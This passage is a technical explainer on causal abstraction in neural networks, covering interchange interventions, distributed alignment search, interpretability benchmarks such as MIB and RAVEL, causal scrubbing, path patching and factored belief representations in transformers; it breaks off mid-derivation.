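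The strictest notion is constructive abstraction, a strong abstraction in which each high-level variable has its own group of low-level variables. The groups can't overlap, but some low-level variables may belong to no group. To specify a constructive abstraction, we only need to choose the groups and a summary function for each. Beckers and Halpern expected this notion to be the most useful in practice, and researchers who study neural networks have mostly built on it. The network may have many more connections than the algorithm, as long as the extra ones don't affect the summaries.

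### Summary variables that share units

The two-unit network fails this test if the groups have to consist of whole units. The inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 3, 1) both give $h_1 = 6$, but $S$ is 3 for the first and 5 for the second, so $h_1$ alone doesn't determine $S$. Neither does $h_2$. The two units together determine $S$, but setting both also overwrites the contribution of $z$.

Geiger and colleagues extended the theory to such cases, because summary variables in neural networks are usually spread over overlapping sets of units. They first re-express the activations in new coordinates and then look for a constructive abstraction among those. An alignment map is an invertible function that does this (their term is "bijective translation"). For the two-unit network we can use

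$$s = \frac{h_1 + h_2}{2}, \qquad r = \frac{h_1 - h_2}{2}, \qquad \text{with inverse} \quad h_1 = s + r, \quad h_2 = s - r$$

In these coordinates, the network computes $s = x + y$ and $r = z$, and outputs $s + r$. Changing coordinates loses no information, since we can always convert back to the original ones.

To set $s$ to 9, we set $h_1$ to $9 + r$ and $h_2$ to $9 - r$. Both values still depend on the input, because $r$ is computed from the units' original mechanisms. An ordinary intervention replaces a mechanism with a constant, so Geiger and colleagues introduce a more general operation, the interventional, which turns old mechanisms into new ones.

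Without restrictions, an interventional could turn a model into any other model with the same variables. Geiger and colleagues therefore use families of interventionals that behave like ordinary interventions, which means that changes to two different variables must give the same result in either order, and a second change to the same variable must override the first. Setting single digits of a number meets both conditions. For example, changing the tens digit of 352 to 7 and the units digit to 4 gives 374 in either order. The digits can therefore be treated as separate variables, although they are parts of one number.

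Under the alignment map above, the algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network. If we set $s$ to any value $c$, the network outputs $c + z$, and so does the algorithm when we set $S$ to $c$.

Any constructive summary combines three operations: leaving variables out, grouping variables, and merging values. Geiger and colleagues illustrate them with a network that finds the larger of two positive numbers:

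$$Y_1 = \mathrm{relu}(x_1 - x_2), \quad Y_2 = \mathrm{relu}(x_2 - x_1), \quad Y_3 = \mathrm{relu}(x_1 + x_2), \quad Z = \tfrac{1}{2}(Y_1 + Y_2 + Y_3)$$

The abstraction leaves out $Y_3$, groups $Y_1$ with $Y_2$, and merges their values into one bit that records which number is larger. The resulting algorithm returns $x_1$ or $x_2$ depending on that bit.

They present this algorithm as a constructive abstraction. It gives the right answer for every input, but merging the values breaks the commuting condition. Suppose the inputs are 1 and 2, and we set $Y_1$ to 5 and $Y_2$ to 0, their values on the inputs 7 and 2. The bit now indicates that the first number is larger, so the algorithm returns $x_1$, which is 1. The network outputs (5 + 0 + 3)/2 = 4 because it also uses the size of the difference, which the pair encodes but the bit omits. The merge therefore violates the abstract invariance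 condition, under which two values may share a summary only if they have the same effects.

### Interchange interventions

Most settings of a network's activations never occur on any input, and it may be unclear what they represent. An interchange intervention avoids them by taking its values from a second run. We run the network on a source input and record the value of an internal variable. We then run it on a base input with that variable set to the recorded value. We do the same with the algorithm and compare its output to the network's.

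*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the method using the base input (1, 2, 3) and the source input (4, 5, 6). In the algorithm, the swap replaces the base value of $S$ with its source value, 9, and keeps the base value of $z$, 3, so the output is 12. In the two-unit network, the units have values (6, 0) on the base and (15, 3) on the source. The table gives the results of four swaps.

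| What we swap | Units after the swap | Output | Accuracy over all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | (15, 0) | 15 | 10% |
| $h_2$ | (6, 3) | 6 | 6.7% |
| both units | (15, 3) | 15 | 10% |
| $s = (h_1 + h_2)/2$ | (12, 6) | 12 | 100% |

Only swapping $s$ gives 12. The base run has $s = 3$ and $r = 3$, and the source run has $s = 9$. Combining the source's $s$ with the base's $r$ sets the two units to 9 + 3 = 12 and 9 − 3 = 6.

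The last column is the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{\text{number of (base, source) pairs with matching outputs}}{\text{number of (base, source) pairs}}$$

The percentages assume that $x$, $y$ and $z$ are digits from 0 to 9 and that we try every pair of base and source inputs. Swapping $h_1$ makes the network output the source's total, which matches the prediction only if the base and source have the same $z$. Swapping $h_2$ doesn't change the output, so the output matches the prediction only if $x + y$ is the same in both. If we always used the same input as base and source, no value would change, and the measure would reduce to the network's ordinary accuracy.

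A common alternative is to train a probe, a small model that reads a quantity off the activations. Geiger, Lu and colleagues show that a probe can mislead, using a network with three hidden units that compute $x + y$, $x + y + z$ and $z$. The network outputs the value of the second unit. A probe can read $x + y$ perfectly from the first unit, but the output doesn't depend on that unit, so swapping its value leaves the output unchanged.

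The two-unit network also has an unused unit, $h_2$. The output depends only on $h_1$, so we could also describe the network as adding all three numbers in one step. The alignment map needs $h_2$ to separate $S$ from $z$. An alignment map can even use the unused unit in the three-unit network. If we change $x + y$ while holding the difference between the first two units constant, the output becomes 12. The definition of causal abstraction permits this, and more flexible maps can fit still more algorithms to the same network.

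### What a swap tests about independence

In the algorithm's causal graph, $x$ and $y$ have arrows to $S$, and $S$ and $z$ have arrows to the output. The graph implies that the output is independent of $x$ and $y$ given $S$ and $z$. It also has no arrow between $S$ and $z$, so we should be able to change either one without affecting the other.

We can't test the screening off by observation if the network adds correctly, because $x + y$ and $z$ together determine the output even if no part of the network represents $S$.

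An interchange intervention tests something stronger, which is whether $x$ and $y$ still affect the output after we have set $S$. Suppose a network has a unit $k = x + y$ and a shortcut from the input:

$$O = \tfrac{1}{2}k + \tfrac{1}{2}(x + y) + z$$

The unit always equals $S$, and the network always gives the right total. But if we swap $k$ from 3 to 9 on the base input (1, 2, 3), the output is 4.5 + 1.5 + 3 = 9 instead of 12, because half the influence of $x$ and $y$ bypasses $k$. Such shortcuts can occur in transformers, where later layers can read information that earlier layers left in the residual stream.

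Swaps also test whether the variable carries anything besides the sum. The sources (4, 5, 6) and (9, 0, 1) both have $S = 9$, so they should have the same effect on any base input. They do when we swap $s$, but when we swap $h_1$, the first source gives an output of 15 and the second gives 10.

Swapping $s$ shows that we can change $S$ and keep the contribution of $z$. To show that we can change the contribution of $z$ and keep $S$, we have to swap $r$. Taking $r = 6$ from the source and keeping $s = 3$ gives the units (9, −3) and the output 9, as the algorithm predicts for $z = 6$. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* therefore requires matching outputs on every pair of inputs for $S$, and a corresponding test of the variable that carries $z$, before we can conclude that the algorithm is an abstraction of the network.

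Neither swap tests whether $S$ and $z$ are statistically independent in the data. If every training example had $z = x + y$, $S$ and $z$ would be perfectly correlated, but a swap could still combine $S = 9$ with $z = 3$. We would learn how the network responds to that combination, but not how often it occurs.

Swaps also don't test values that no input produces. With digits as inputs, $S$ is never more than 18, so no swap can set it to 40. Geiger and colleagues leave the summary of such states undefined, so even an exact abstraction in their sense may cover only states that some input can produce. Interchange intervention accuracy compares only outputs, whereas the commuting condition applies to every variable in the algorithm. If a swap wrongly changes another internal variable but the output is still right, interchange intervention accuracy doesn't detect the error.

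### Approximate abstraction

Trained networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers need a measure of how close they come. Geiger and colleagues score how similar the summarised network and the algorithm are after an intervention, then combine the scores over a probability distribution of interventions using a statistic such as the mean. Interchange intervention accuracy is the special case where matching outputs score 1, all others score 0, and the statistic is the mean. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) uses the largest distance over all interventions instead of an average.

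The average error and the largest error can give different impressions. In an example from Geiger and colleagues, the low-level model adds whole numbers and the high-level model adds only multiples of ten. Rounding each number down to a multiple of ten turns 27 + 35 into 20 + 30 = 50, but the true sum, 62, rounds down to 60. The error is 10 when the final digits produce a carry, which happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs, and 0 otherwise. The average error is therefore 4.5 and the largest is 10. We can't tell from the average alone that all the errors come from one missing variable, the carry.

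A high score on sampled pairs doesn't prove that an abstraction is exact, partly because the sample may miss rare failures. With three digits, there are 1,000 possible inputs and a million pairs of inputs. If 1,000 randomly chosen pairs all match, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3% at the 95% confidence level, or 3,000 of the million pairs.

If a task is small enough, we can test every possible swap. Geiger and colleagues set the weights of a network by hand so that it compares two pairs of shapes, a task with 81 possible inputs. Swapping one intermediate variable gives 6,561 combinations of base and source, and swapping both from separate sources gives 531,441. Their code confirms that the network and the algorithm agree. No one could do this for a language model, which accepts far too many prompts.

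Which pairs a researcher chooses can matter more than how many. If every source has the same $z$ as its base, swapping $h_1$ scores 100% even though $h_1$ doesn't represent $S$, and adding more pairs of this kind wouldn't expose the mistake. Only pairs whose source and base have different values of $z$ can distinguish $S$ from the total.

The score also depends on how many outputs are possible, and the shapes task has only two, true and false. Suppose we swap a part of the network that has no effect on the output and claim that it represents whether the first pair matches. With three equally likely shapes, a pair matches one time in three, so the base and source agree about the first pair with probability 1/9 + 4/9 = 5/9. If the network answers every ordinary input correctly, the idle part therefore scores 56%, compared with 6.7% for the idle unit $h_2$ in the addition task. A score of 80%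 would be much weaker evidence in the shapes task than in the addition task.

### Abstraction in category theory

*Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) and Lorenz and Tull's *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) give the various definitions a common form using category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies processes and how they combine. In both, an abstraction is a natural transformation, a family of translation maps that satisfies a version of the commuting condition. Under this condition, translating the inputs and then running the high-level process gives the same result as running the low-level process and then translating its outputs.

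Beckers and Halpern conjectured that every strong abstraction is constructive, given a few minor technical conditions. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* presents strong abstractions that are not constructive, because their high-level variables don't correspond to separate groups of low-level variables.

Lorenz and Tull distinguish upward from downward abstraction. An upward abstraction maps a particular intervention on the network, such as setting the units to 12 and 6, to its counterpart in the algorithm. A downward abstraction maps a general question about the algorithm, such as how the output depends on the inputs and on whatever value we give $S$, to the matching question about the network. Most definitions in the literature are upward, but Lorenz and Tull argue that the downward form is more fundamental.

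Lorenz and Tull also propose a stricter standard, mechanism-level abstraction. Constructive abstraction requires the algorithm as a whole to respond to interventions as the network does. Mechanism-level abstraction also requires each step of the algorithm to correspond to its own piece of the network, so in the addition example we would have to match $S = x + y$ and $O = S + z$ separately. Lorenz and Tull prove which groupings of low-level variables allow this, but leave open how often typical abstractions meet the standard.

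## How are such abstractions found and tested in language models?

In the two-unit addition network, we could work out the alignment map from the weights. Nobody can do this for a language model, so researchers write down an algorithm the model might use, then search its activations for parts that behave like the algorithm's variables.

In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), Geiger, Lu and colleagues carried out an early search of this kind on BERT, a transformer they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences contained quantifiers such as "every" and "some", adjectives, adverbs and negations. Their high-level model was a tree that works out how each phrase in the first sentence relates logically to the matching phrase in the second, then combines these relations step by step into a verdict. They swapped activations between inputs and compared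 BERT's verdicts with the tree's. BERT matched parts of the tree, while a simpler network trained on the same task matched none of it. Where the match held, BERT's verdict depended on a pair of phrases only through the logical relation between them.

This approach tried one location after another and assumed that each variable had its own units. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to remove both limitations. DAS uses gradient descent to learn a rotation of the activations, so it can find variables that share units.

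### A rotation in two dimensions

The true/false network from the start of this report outputs "true" only if both of its inputs are 1. Its weights rotate the two inputs by 20 degrees, so each hidden unit contains a mixture of both. On the base input [0, 1], the output is "false". If we take the first input from the source input [1, 1], the output should become "true". But replacing the first hidden unit's value with its value on the source, 0.60, gives an output of −0.26, which is still "false".

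If we rotate the activations back by 20 degrees, the first coordinate equals the first input. We can then swap that coordinate and undo the rotation, which gives an output of 0.08, or "true". We know the angle here from the weights, but DAS has to learn it from examples of what the output should be after each swap.

### Distributed alignment search, step by step

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) used DAS to study how Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?"

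They first wrote a simple algorithm with three variables: the starting month, the offset and the answer. In its causal graph, the starting month and the offset each have an arrow to the answer.

Next, to choose where to look, they ran preliminary swaps of the whole residual stream. The offset arrived at the last token around layer 15 and the answer appeared there around layer 18, so they concentrated on that token and searched every layer.

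They then generated 4,096 random pairs of base and source prompts, using only prompts that Llama answered correctly. Suppose the base is "two months after April" and the source is "six months after October". If we replace the base's starting month with the source's, the algorithm computes two months after October, so the network should answer "December". If we replace the offset instead, the network should answer "October", which is six months after April.

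To learn the rotation, let $h_b$ and $h_s$ be the residual stream on the base and the source. The matrix $R$ has $k$ columns of length 1, all at right angles, which pick out a $k$-dimensional subspace of the stream's 4,096 dimensions. The swap replaces $h_b$ with

$$h = h_b + R\,(R^\top h_s - R^\top h_b)$$

The product $R^\top h$ gives the $k$ coordinates inside the subspace. The formula exchanges the base's coordinates for the source's and leaves everything at right angles to the subspace as it was. Let $y^*_{b,s}$ be the answer that the algorithm gives after the swap, and $P_R$ the probability that the network gives to it. The loss over $n$ training pairs is

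$$\mathcal{L}(R) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{(b,s)} \log P_R\big(y^*_{b,s} \mid b, s\big)$$

Gradient descent changes only $R$. The network's own weights stay frozen, so training cannot teach the network to use its activations differently.

Finally, they measured interchange intervention accuracy on 512 pairs held out from training. They repeated the procedure at all 32 layers, before and after each layer's MLP, and for every subspace size from 1 to 8, for a total of 512 searches per variable. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a variant, Boundless DAS, that learns the size of the subspace along with the rotation.

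DAS can succeed where inspecting the weights fails. In the task with two pairs of shapes, *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* reports 100% accuracy when aligning a trained network with an algorithm that first checks whether each pair matches. It also reports 100% for a language model that judges whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". But closer analysis showed that the supposed variable for this relation consisted of separate representations of the two words. Both networks got the same score, although only the shapes network had computed its relation by that point.

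### How Llama adds months

The table shows the accuracy Feucht and colleagues found at layer 18. They located the two inputs just before the layer's MLP and the answer just after it.

| Task | Starting point | Offset | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Ordinary addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

After the MLP, accuracy for the starting month falls by about 80 points, which suggests that the MLP combines that month with the offset. But the three-variable algorithm doesn't specify how. Earlier work had found that language models arrange the months in a circle, so Llama might move six steps around the circle from August. Or it might treat August as 8, add 6 to get 14, and convert 14 to February. Both methods predict the same month after every swap in the table.

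The second method has an extra variable, the sum. If $C$ is the starting month and $N$ is the offset, its high-level graph is

$$K = \text{number}(C), \qquad S = N + K, \qquad \text{answer} = \text{month}(S \bmod 12)$$

Feucht and colleagues tested for $S$ by swapping activations between tasks. When they copied the relevant subspace from a months question into an addition prompt, Llama output the sum in over 60% of cases (counting some answers that were exactly 100 too large) and never output a month. Sums of 9 and 21 both lead to September, but they produced different numbers. A position on a circle of twelve months would be the same for both sums, so it could not explain the difference. Copying in the opposite direction, from "6+8=" into a months question, made Llama answer "February". At layer 18, such swaps worked about as often as Llama answers ordinary months questions correctly.

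The sum also helps explain Llama's mistakes. Llama correctly answers every months question whose sum is at most 12, but only 55% of those with larger sums. If it were moving around a circle, crossing from December to January should be no harder than any other step. On the questions Llama got wrong, copying the subspace into an addition prompt still produced the correct sum 63% of the time. Many of the errors must therefore occur when Llama converts the sum into a month.

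Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 of the units in the MLP at layer 18, about 0.2% of them. Zeroing these units cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. When they kept these units and zeroed every other unit in that MLP, accuracy was 86%. The units fall into groups whose responses repeat each time the sum increases by 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. The group with a cycle of 10 tracks the final digit, and the group with a cycle of 2 tracks whether the sum is odd or even. This is what Feucht and colleagues mean by base-10 addition. It differs from the method taught in school because no group has to compute a carry.

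The evidence is less clear for weekdays, where the recovered sums were consistently shifted by 4, as if Monday were day 5. Feucht and colleagues say they don't understand how Llama numbers the days. They also didn't study how Llama converts sums into months, or whether other models add the same way.

### Which variables the search finds

It's hard to judge a method from one successful case, since researchers choose their own tasks and measures. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which fixes the models, tasks, pairs of prompts and scoring. Its tasks include two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and multiple-choice school science questions from a collection called ARC.

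The high-level graph for multiple choice is a chain from the question to the position of the correct option, then to that option's label. Suppose the base prompt labels its options X, C, P and A, and the second is correct, while in the source prompt the fourth is correct. Swapping in the source's position should make the network answer "A", whatever labels the source uses. Swapping in the source's label should make the network answer with that label.

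For each variable in the benchmark, the table in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) gives the accuracy at the best layer of Llama-3.1-8B for a random subspace, the whole activation vector, and the subspace that DAS found.

| Variable | Random subspace | Whole vector | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label, colour questions | 31% | 100% | 100% |
| Position, colour questions | 33% | 68% | 91% |
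| Label, science questions | 28% | 100% | 99% |
| Position, science questions | 33% | 72% | 84% |
| Carry, addition | 26% | 45% | 65% |

The perfect score for the label is unsurprising, because the last token has to carry the answer at some point, and swapping the whole vector there moves the answer across. The success with the position is more interesting, because swapping the subspace works much better than swapping the whole vector. DAS has therefore separated the position from other information that the answer depends on. The result shows that the model determines which option is right before it retrieves that option's label.

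The search did not locate the carry well. In Gemma-2-2B, a smaller model from Google, DAS reached 35%, compared with 26% for a random subspace. Gemma gets 65% of the additions right, so it may have no reliable carry to find. Llama gets 96% right, which makes its DAS score of 65% harder to explain, unless it adds without a carry. Researchers dispute whether language models have such a variable at all. These scores are also less certain than the others because, as Muratore and Mathis note, different versions of the benchmark give different values for them.

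Among the methods that Mueller and colleagues compared, DAS was best at locating variables, and sparse autoencoders did no better than the network's individual units. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers train it without specifying the variable they want to find, so DAS has an advantage in this comparison. The *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a competition on the same benchmark, reports substantial improvements from methods that learn non-linear maps. Muratore and Mathis use only linear maps because they consider success with a more flexible map weaker evidence.

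### What the algorithm contributes to the search

The DAS loss uses only the algorithm's answer after a swap. Muratore and Mathis point out that we can therefore train a subspace without an algorithm. Their method needs a list of possible answers and a rule such as "take the position from the source", and it gets the source's position from the network's own answer. With randomly paired prompts, it located the position in Gemma with 90.8% accuracy, compared with 91.4% for training on the benchmark's chosen pairs and correct answers.

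Researchers can therefore study questions that no short algorithm can answer. Muratore and Mathis trained one subspace on Gemma's own answers to ARC science questions and another on the correct answers. They tested both on 111 pairs in which Gemma had answered the source question wrongly. After the swap, Gemma repeated the source's wrong answer 85.9% of the time with the first subspace and 72.1% with the second. The position variable therefore describes the option Gemma has selected, whether or not it is correct.

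They also changed the option labels from letters to digits. Swapping the position from a question with digits into one with letters still worked on at least 92% of pairs. The opposite swap worked on less than half, although Gemma answers 95% of the questions with digits correctly. Gemma must partly rely on something other than the position when the labels are digits, so an abstraction that holds for one format can fail for another that looks almost the same to a person.

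### Changing one attribute and leaving the others alone

A swap can have unintended effects as well as the intended one. To change the continent that a model associates with Paris, we could replace everything it represents about Paris with what it represents about Tokyo. The model would then output that Paris is in Asia, but it might also output that people there speak Japanese.

*RAVEL* (2024) is a benchmark that tests for both effects. Its Cause score is the share of swaps after which the chosen attribute takes the source's value. Its Iso score (for "isolate") measures how often the other attributes keep their original values. The Disentangle score is a weighted average of the two. With equal weights, replacing the whole representation of Paris would get a Cause score of 1, an Iso score of 0, and a Disentangle score of 0.5. A swap with no effect would also get 0.5, from a Cause score of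 0 and an Iso score of 1.

A swap doesn't test whether the attributes are statistically independent in the data. *RAVEL* warns that a perfect score may be impossible, because a model may not represent two attributes separately enough for any swap to change one without changing the other.

### Searching faster with optimal transport

DAS has to learn a new rotation for each place it searches. In *PLOT*, Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026) report that a full search for two variables in Gemma-2-2B took about eight and a half hours. PLOT (progressive localization via optimal transport) shortens this search by first finding promising places without gradient descent.

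PLOT starts by swapping the value of each high-level variable in the algorithm on many pairs of inputs and recording how the output changes. This record is the variable's signature. PLOT does the same for each candidate site in the network, which may be a whole layer, a group of units, or a group of principal components (the directions in which the activations vary most). A site that plays the role of a variable should have a signature similar to that variable's.

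Optimal transport then matches all the variables with all the sites at once. We can picture each variable as a pile of sand and each site as a hole, and look for the cheapest way to move the sand. If $u_i$ is the signature of variable $i$ and $v_j$ is the signature of site $j$, the method chooses amounts $\Pi_{ij}$ to minimise

$$\sum_{i,j} \Pi_{ij}\,\lVert u_i - v_j \rVert^2$$

plus a small penalty that makes the calculation faster. All the sand must leave its pile. In the standard version every hole must also be filled, but PLOT can drop this requirement when many of the sites are likely to be irrelevant.

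The amounts show which sites best match each variable. PLOT uses a second set of pairs to decide how many of these sites to swap and how strongly, and a third set to measure accuracy. It can also match layers first, then search for smaller sites within the best layer or pass that layer to DAS.

| Task and network | Full DAS | DAS guided by PLOT | PLOT alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two pairs of objects, small network | 99.7% in 184 s | not reported | 99.3% in 4 s |
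| Adding 4-bit numbers, recurrent network | 99.1% in 55 s | 99.1% in 15 s | 93.6% in 20 s |
| Colour questions, Gemma-2-2B | 89.6% in 510 min | 87.5% in 25 min | 86.1% in 68 min |

In the second task, the high-level model is binary addition and the variables are its carries. The network reads one digit of each number at a time, starting from the right, and keeps only a list of 16 values between steps. The carry has to be in that list if the network adds correctly, which may be why it was much easier to find than in the language models.

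For Gemma, guiding DAS with PLOT made the search about 20 times faster and lowered accuracy by 2 points, which is no more than the typical variation between repeated runs. The case for using PLOT alone is weaker, because a method that learns which principal components to swap was almost as accurate and much faster, reaching 85.7% in 15 minutes.

### Causal scrubbing

The tests described so far change a variable and check whether the output changes as predicted. Causal scrubbing, which Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at Redwood Research proposed in 2022, instead keeps the variable fixed and checks whether the model's behaviour stays the same.

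Suppose a part $A$ of the network is claimed to affect the output only through the information it carries about a feature $F$ of the input. To test this, we run the network on a prompt, but replace the value of $A$ with its value on a randomly chosen prompt that has the same $F$. If the claim is right, the replacement should not change the output.

In the addition network, let $F$ be $x + y$. The input (1, 2, 3) gives the output 6, and the input (3, 0, 8) has the same $x + y$. To test the claim that the average of the two units represents $x + y$, we run the network on (1, 2, 3) but replace that average with its value on (3, 0, 8). The average is 3 on both inputs, so the output stays at 6. To test the false claim that the first unit represents $x + y$, we replace that unit's value with its value on (3, 0, 8), which is 11, and the output changes to 11.

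The random replacement imposes a conditional independence. Let $x$ be the original prompt, $f$ its value of $F$, and $a'$ the replacement activation. Then

$$P(a', x \mid f) = P(a' \mid f)\,P(x \mid f)$$

In the intact network, the prompt completely determines $A$, so this equation is generally false for the original activation. Causal scrubbing makes the equation true and checks whether the network still performs as well, which tests whether later layers use anything about $A$ besides $F$.

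A full hypothesis usually involves several parts and features. Scrubbing works backwards from the output and draws a separate prompt for each part, so that the parts share only what the hypothesis says they share. Parts that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant get activations from completely random prompts. A common score is the share of the network's performance that survives. If $L$ is the network's average loss, this is

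$$\frac{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

where $L_{\text{random}}$ is the loss after replacing everything at random. With losses of 3.0 for random replacement, 2.2 after scrubbing and 2.0 for the original network, the hypothesis would preserve 80% of the performance.

A high score can be uninformative. If $F$ is the whole prompt, the only matching prompt is the original, so nothing changes and the hypothesis passes. Any claim about a part that has no effect on the output also passes. Because the score is an average, improvements on some prompts can hide damage on others. Interchange interventions handle the first two problems better because they require the output to change in a specific way.

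### Path patching

Swapping a component's value affects everything that uses it. Path patching, described by Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues in 2023, instead tests a single arrow in the causal graph. To test the arrow from $A$ to $B$, we compute $B$ using the value $A$ takes on another input, while everything else that uses $A$ gets the original value.

This is easy in a transformer because the residual stream is a sum. If a head contributed $a$ to the stream and would contribute $a'$ on the other input, we add $a' - a$ to what $B$ receives and leave the stream unchanged for every other component.

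Changing one arrow at a time can reveal effects that partly cancel. In the earlier example of compensation, $B = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}A$ and $Y = A + B$, with $A$ normally equal to 2. Setting $A$ to 0 reduces $Y$ from 2 to 1. If we set $A$ to 0 only along the arrow from $A$ to $Y$, $B$ stays at 0 and $Y$ falls to 0. If we do so only along the arrow from $A$ to $B$, $B$ rises to 1 and $Y$ rises to 3. The direct effect is −2 and the effect through $B$ is +1, which add up to the total of −1.

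A large model has too many arrows to test each one like this. Mueller and colleagues' benchmark has a separate track for methods that search for a circuit, a small set of components and arrows that accounts for most of a behaviour. The benchmark scores a circuit by replacing everything outside it with values from another input and measuring how much of the behaviour remains. The best methods either used gradients to estimate how important each arrow was or learned which arrows to keep.

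### Choosing and testing on the same data

All these searches compare many candidates, and the best score is usually higher than that candidate's true accuracy. Suppose 500 candidate subspaces all have a true accuracy of 80%, and we test each on 100 pairs. If their errors are independent, the best will typically score about 91%. We would need to test it on new pairs to find out that it is no better than the others. This is why PLOT uses separate data for matching, choosing and testing.

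Feucht and colleagues trained and tested on different pairs, but they used the test scores to choose the size of the subspace. With 512 test pairs, this can't have inflated the scores much. Even after a standard correction for all 512 searches, a score of 97.5% for the offset implies a true accuracy of at least about 88%.

A more serious limitation is that there are only 288 months questions, and Llama answers 188 of them correctly. The 4,096 pairs must reuse these prompts many times, so most test pairs are new combinations of prompts that DAS had already seen. The swaps between tasks are better evidence, because Feucht and colleagues trained the subspaces on each task separately, never on mixed pairs.

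Another problem arises when a researcher looks at the results during a test. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid if we choose the number of tests in advance. If we keep checking and stop as soon as the result looks good, the chance of error is greater than 5%. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* addresses this with confidence sequences, which are intervals that hold after every number of tests at once. In the simplest version, the interval after $n$ tests is the average score plus or minus

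$$b_n = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}, \qquad \delta_n = \frac{6\,\delta}{\pi^2 n^2}$$

where $\delta$ is the total chance of error. The values of $\delta_n$ add up to $\delta$, so we can look after every test and the chance that any of the intervals is wrong is still at most $\delta$. This protection makes the interval wider. After 2,000 tests with $\delta$ = 5%, it is ±7.0 points, compared with ±3.0 for the corresponding interval with a number of tests fixed in advance.

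A second version gives much narrower intervals when the scores vary little. In this version, a hypothetical gambler bets against the claim that the true average is $m$. If the claim is true, the bets are fair, and the gambler's money has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value. We can therefore reject $m$ whenever that happens, however often we have checked.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* applies both methods to GPT-2's completion of sentences about Mary and John. The researcher copied the activations of 13 heads from a normal prompt into a corrupted one and measured how much of the margin between the two names this restored. The average was 97%. The gambling method needed 102 tests to establish that the true average is at least 90%, while the simpler method needed 1,875.

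Researchers also adapt their tests as they go, for example by trying more pairs like the ones that failed. A plain average would then underestimate the accuracy. One proposed solution is to draw, say, 70% of the tests from the original distribution and 30% from the suspected failures, then weight the results to compensate. Suppose one type of pair makes up 1% of the original distribution and all of the extra tests. It then makes up 30.7% of the mixture, so each of its results gets a weight of 0.01/0.307, or about 0.03, and every other result gets 1.43. The weighted average still estimates accuracy on the original distribution. In one experiment, this method roughly doubled the number of tests needed to confirm a high score, so it is more useful for finding failures than for confirming accuracy.

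These guarantees apply to an explanation chosen before the test, so an explanation found by a search still has to be tested on new data. The simplest correction for comparing $K$ candidates on the same data is to divide $\delta$ by $K$.

The guarantees also depend on which interventions we sample. For a network that recognises handwritten digits, a simplified version with half of one layer's units agreed with the original 99% of the time when each remaining unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% of the time when the chance was 50%.

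## Do networks learn to represent conditionally independent parts separately?

Small transformers learn to represent the hidden parts that generate their training data separately, at least when those parts are independent given the tokens seen so far. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) generated such data, predicted how a network would store information about each part, and compared the prediction with trained networks.

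The conditional independence here is a property of the process that generates the data, not of the network's units, which are trivially independent once we fix the input. The network receives the data as a single stream of tokens, so it has to learn from the tokens' statistics that there are separate parts.

### Beliefs about a hidden state

A hidden Markov model is a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits a token at each step. Shai and colleagues use one called Mess3, which has three states, numbered 0, 1 and 2. At each step it stays in its current state with probability 0.7 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.15. It then emits the number of its new state with probability 0.6 and each of the other two numbers with probability 0.2.

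Given the current hidden state, future tokens are independent of past ones. An observer who can't see the state can therefore predict future tokens as well as possible by tracking the probability of each state given the tokens so far. These probabilities are the observer's belief state.

Suppose all three states are equally likely at first, and the first token is 0. The belief becomes 0.6 for state 0 and 0.2 for each of the others. The process may then move, which lowers the probability of state 0 to 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.48. If the next token is also 0, the probability rises to

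$$\frac{0.48 \times 0.6}{0.48 \times 0.6 + 0.52 \times 0.2} \approx 0.73$$

The three probabilities add up to 1, so two numbers specify them. We can draw each belief as a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. Work published in 2024 found that a transformer trained on a single process of this kind represents these points in its residual stream, and that a linear map can recover them.

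### Why beliefs about separate parts can stay separate

If two such processes run side by side, there are nine combinations of hidden states. A belief about the combinations takes eight numbers, while separate beliefs about each process take only four in total. The separate beliefs are enough if the two hidden states are independent given the tokens, because the probability of any combination is then the product of the two states' probabilities.

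Whether they stay independent depends on what a token reveals. Let $s$ and $r$ be the hidden states of the two parts, and $s'$ and $r'$ their next states. Shai and colleagues call the process conditionally independent if, for every token $x$,

$$P(x, s', r' \mid s, r) = F_x(s, s')\; G_x(r, r')$$

where $F_x$ involves only the first part and $G_x$ only the second. Now suppose that the current beliefs are independent, so that the combination of $s$ and $r$ has probability $b(s)\,c(r)$. After the token $x$, the new belief is proportional to

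$$\sum_{s,r} b(s)\,c(r)\,F_x(s,s')\,G_x(r,r') = \Big[\sum_s b(s)\,F_x(s,s')\Big]\Big[\sum_r c(r)\,G_x(r,r')\Big]$$

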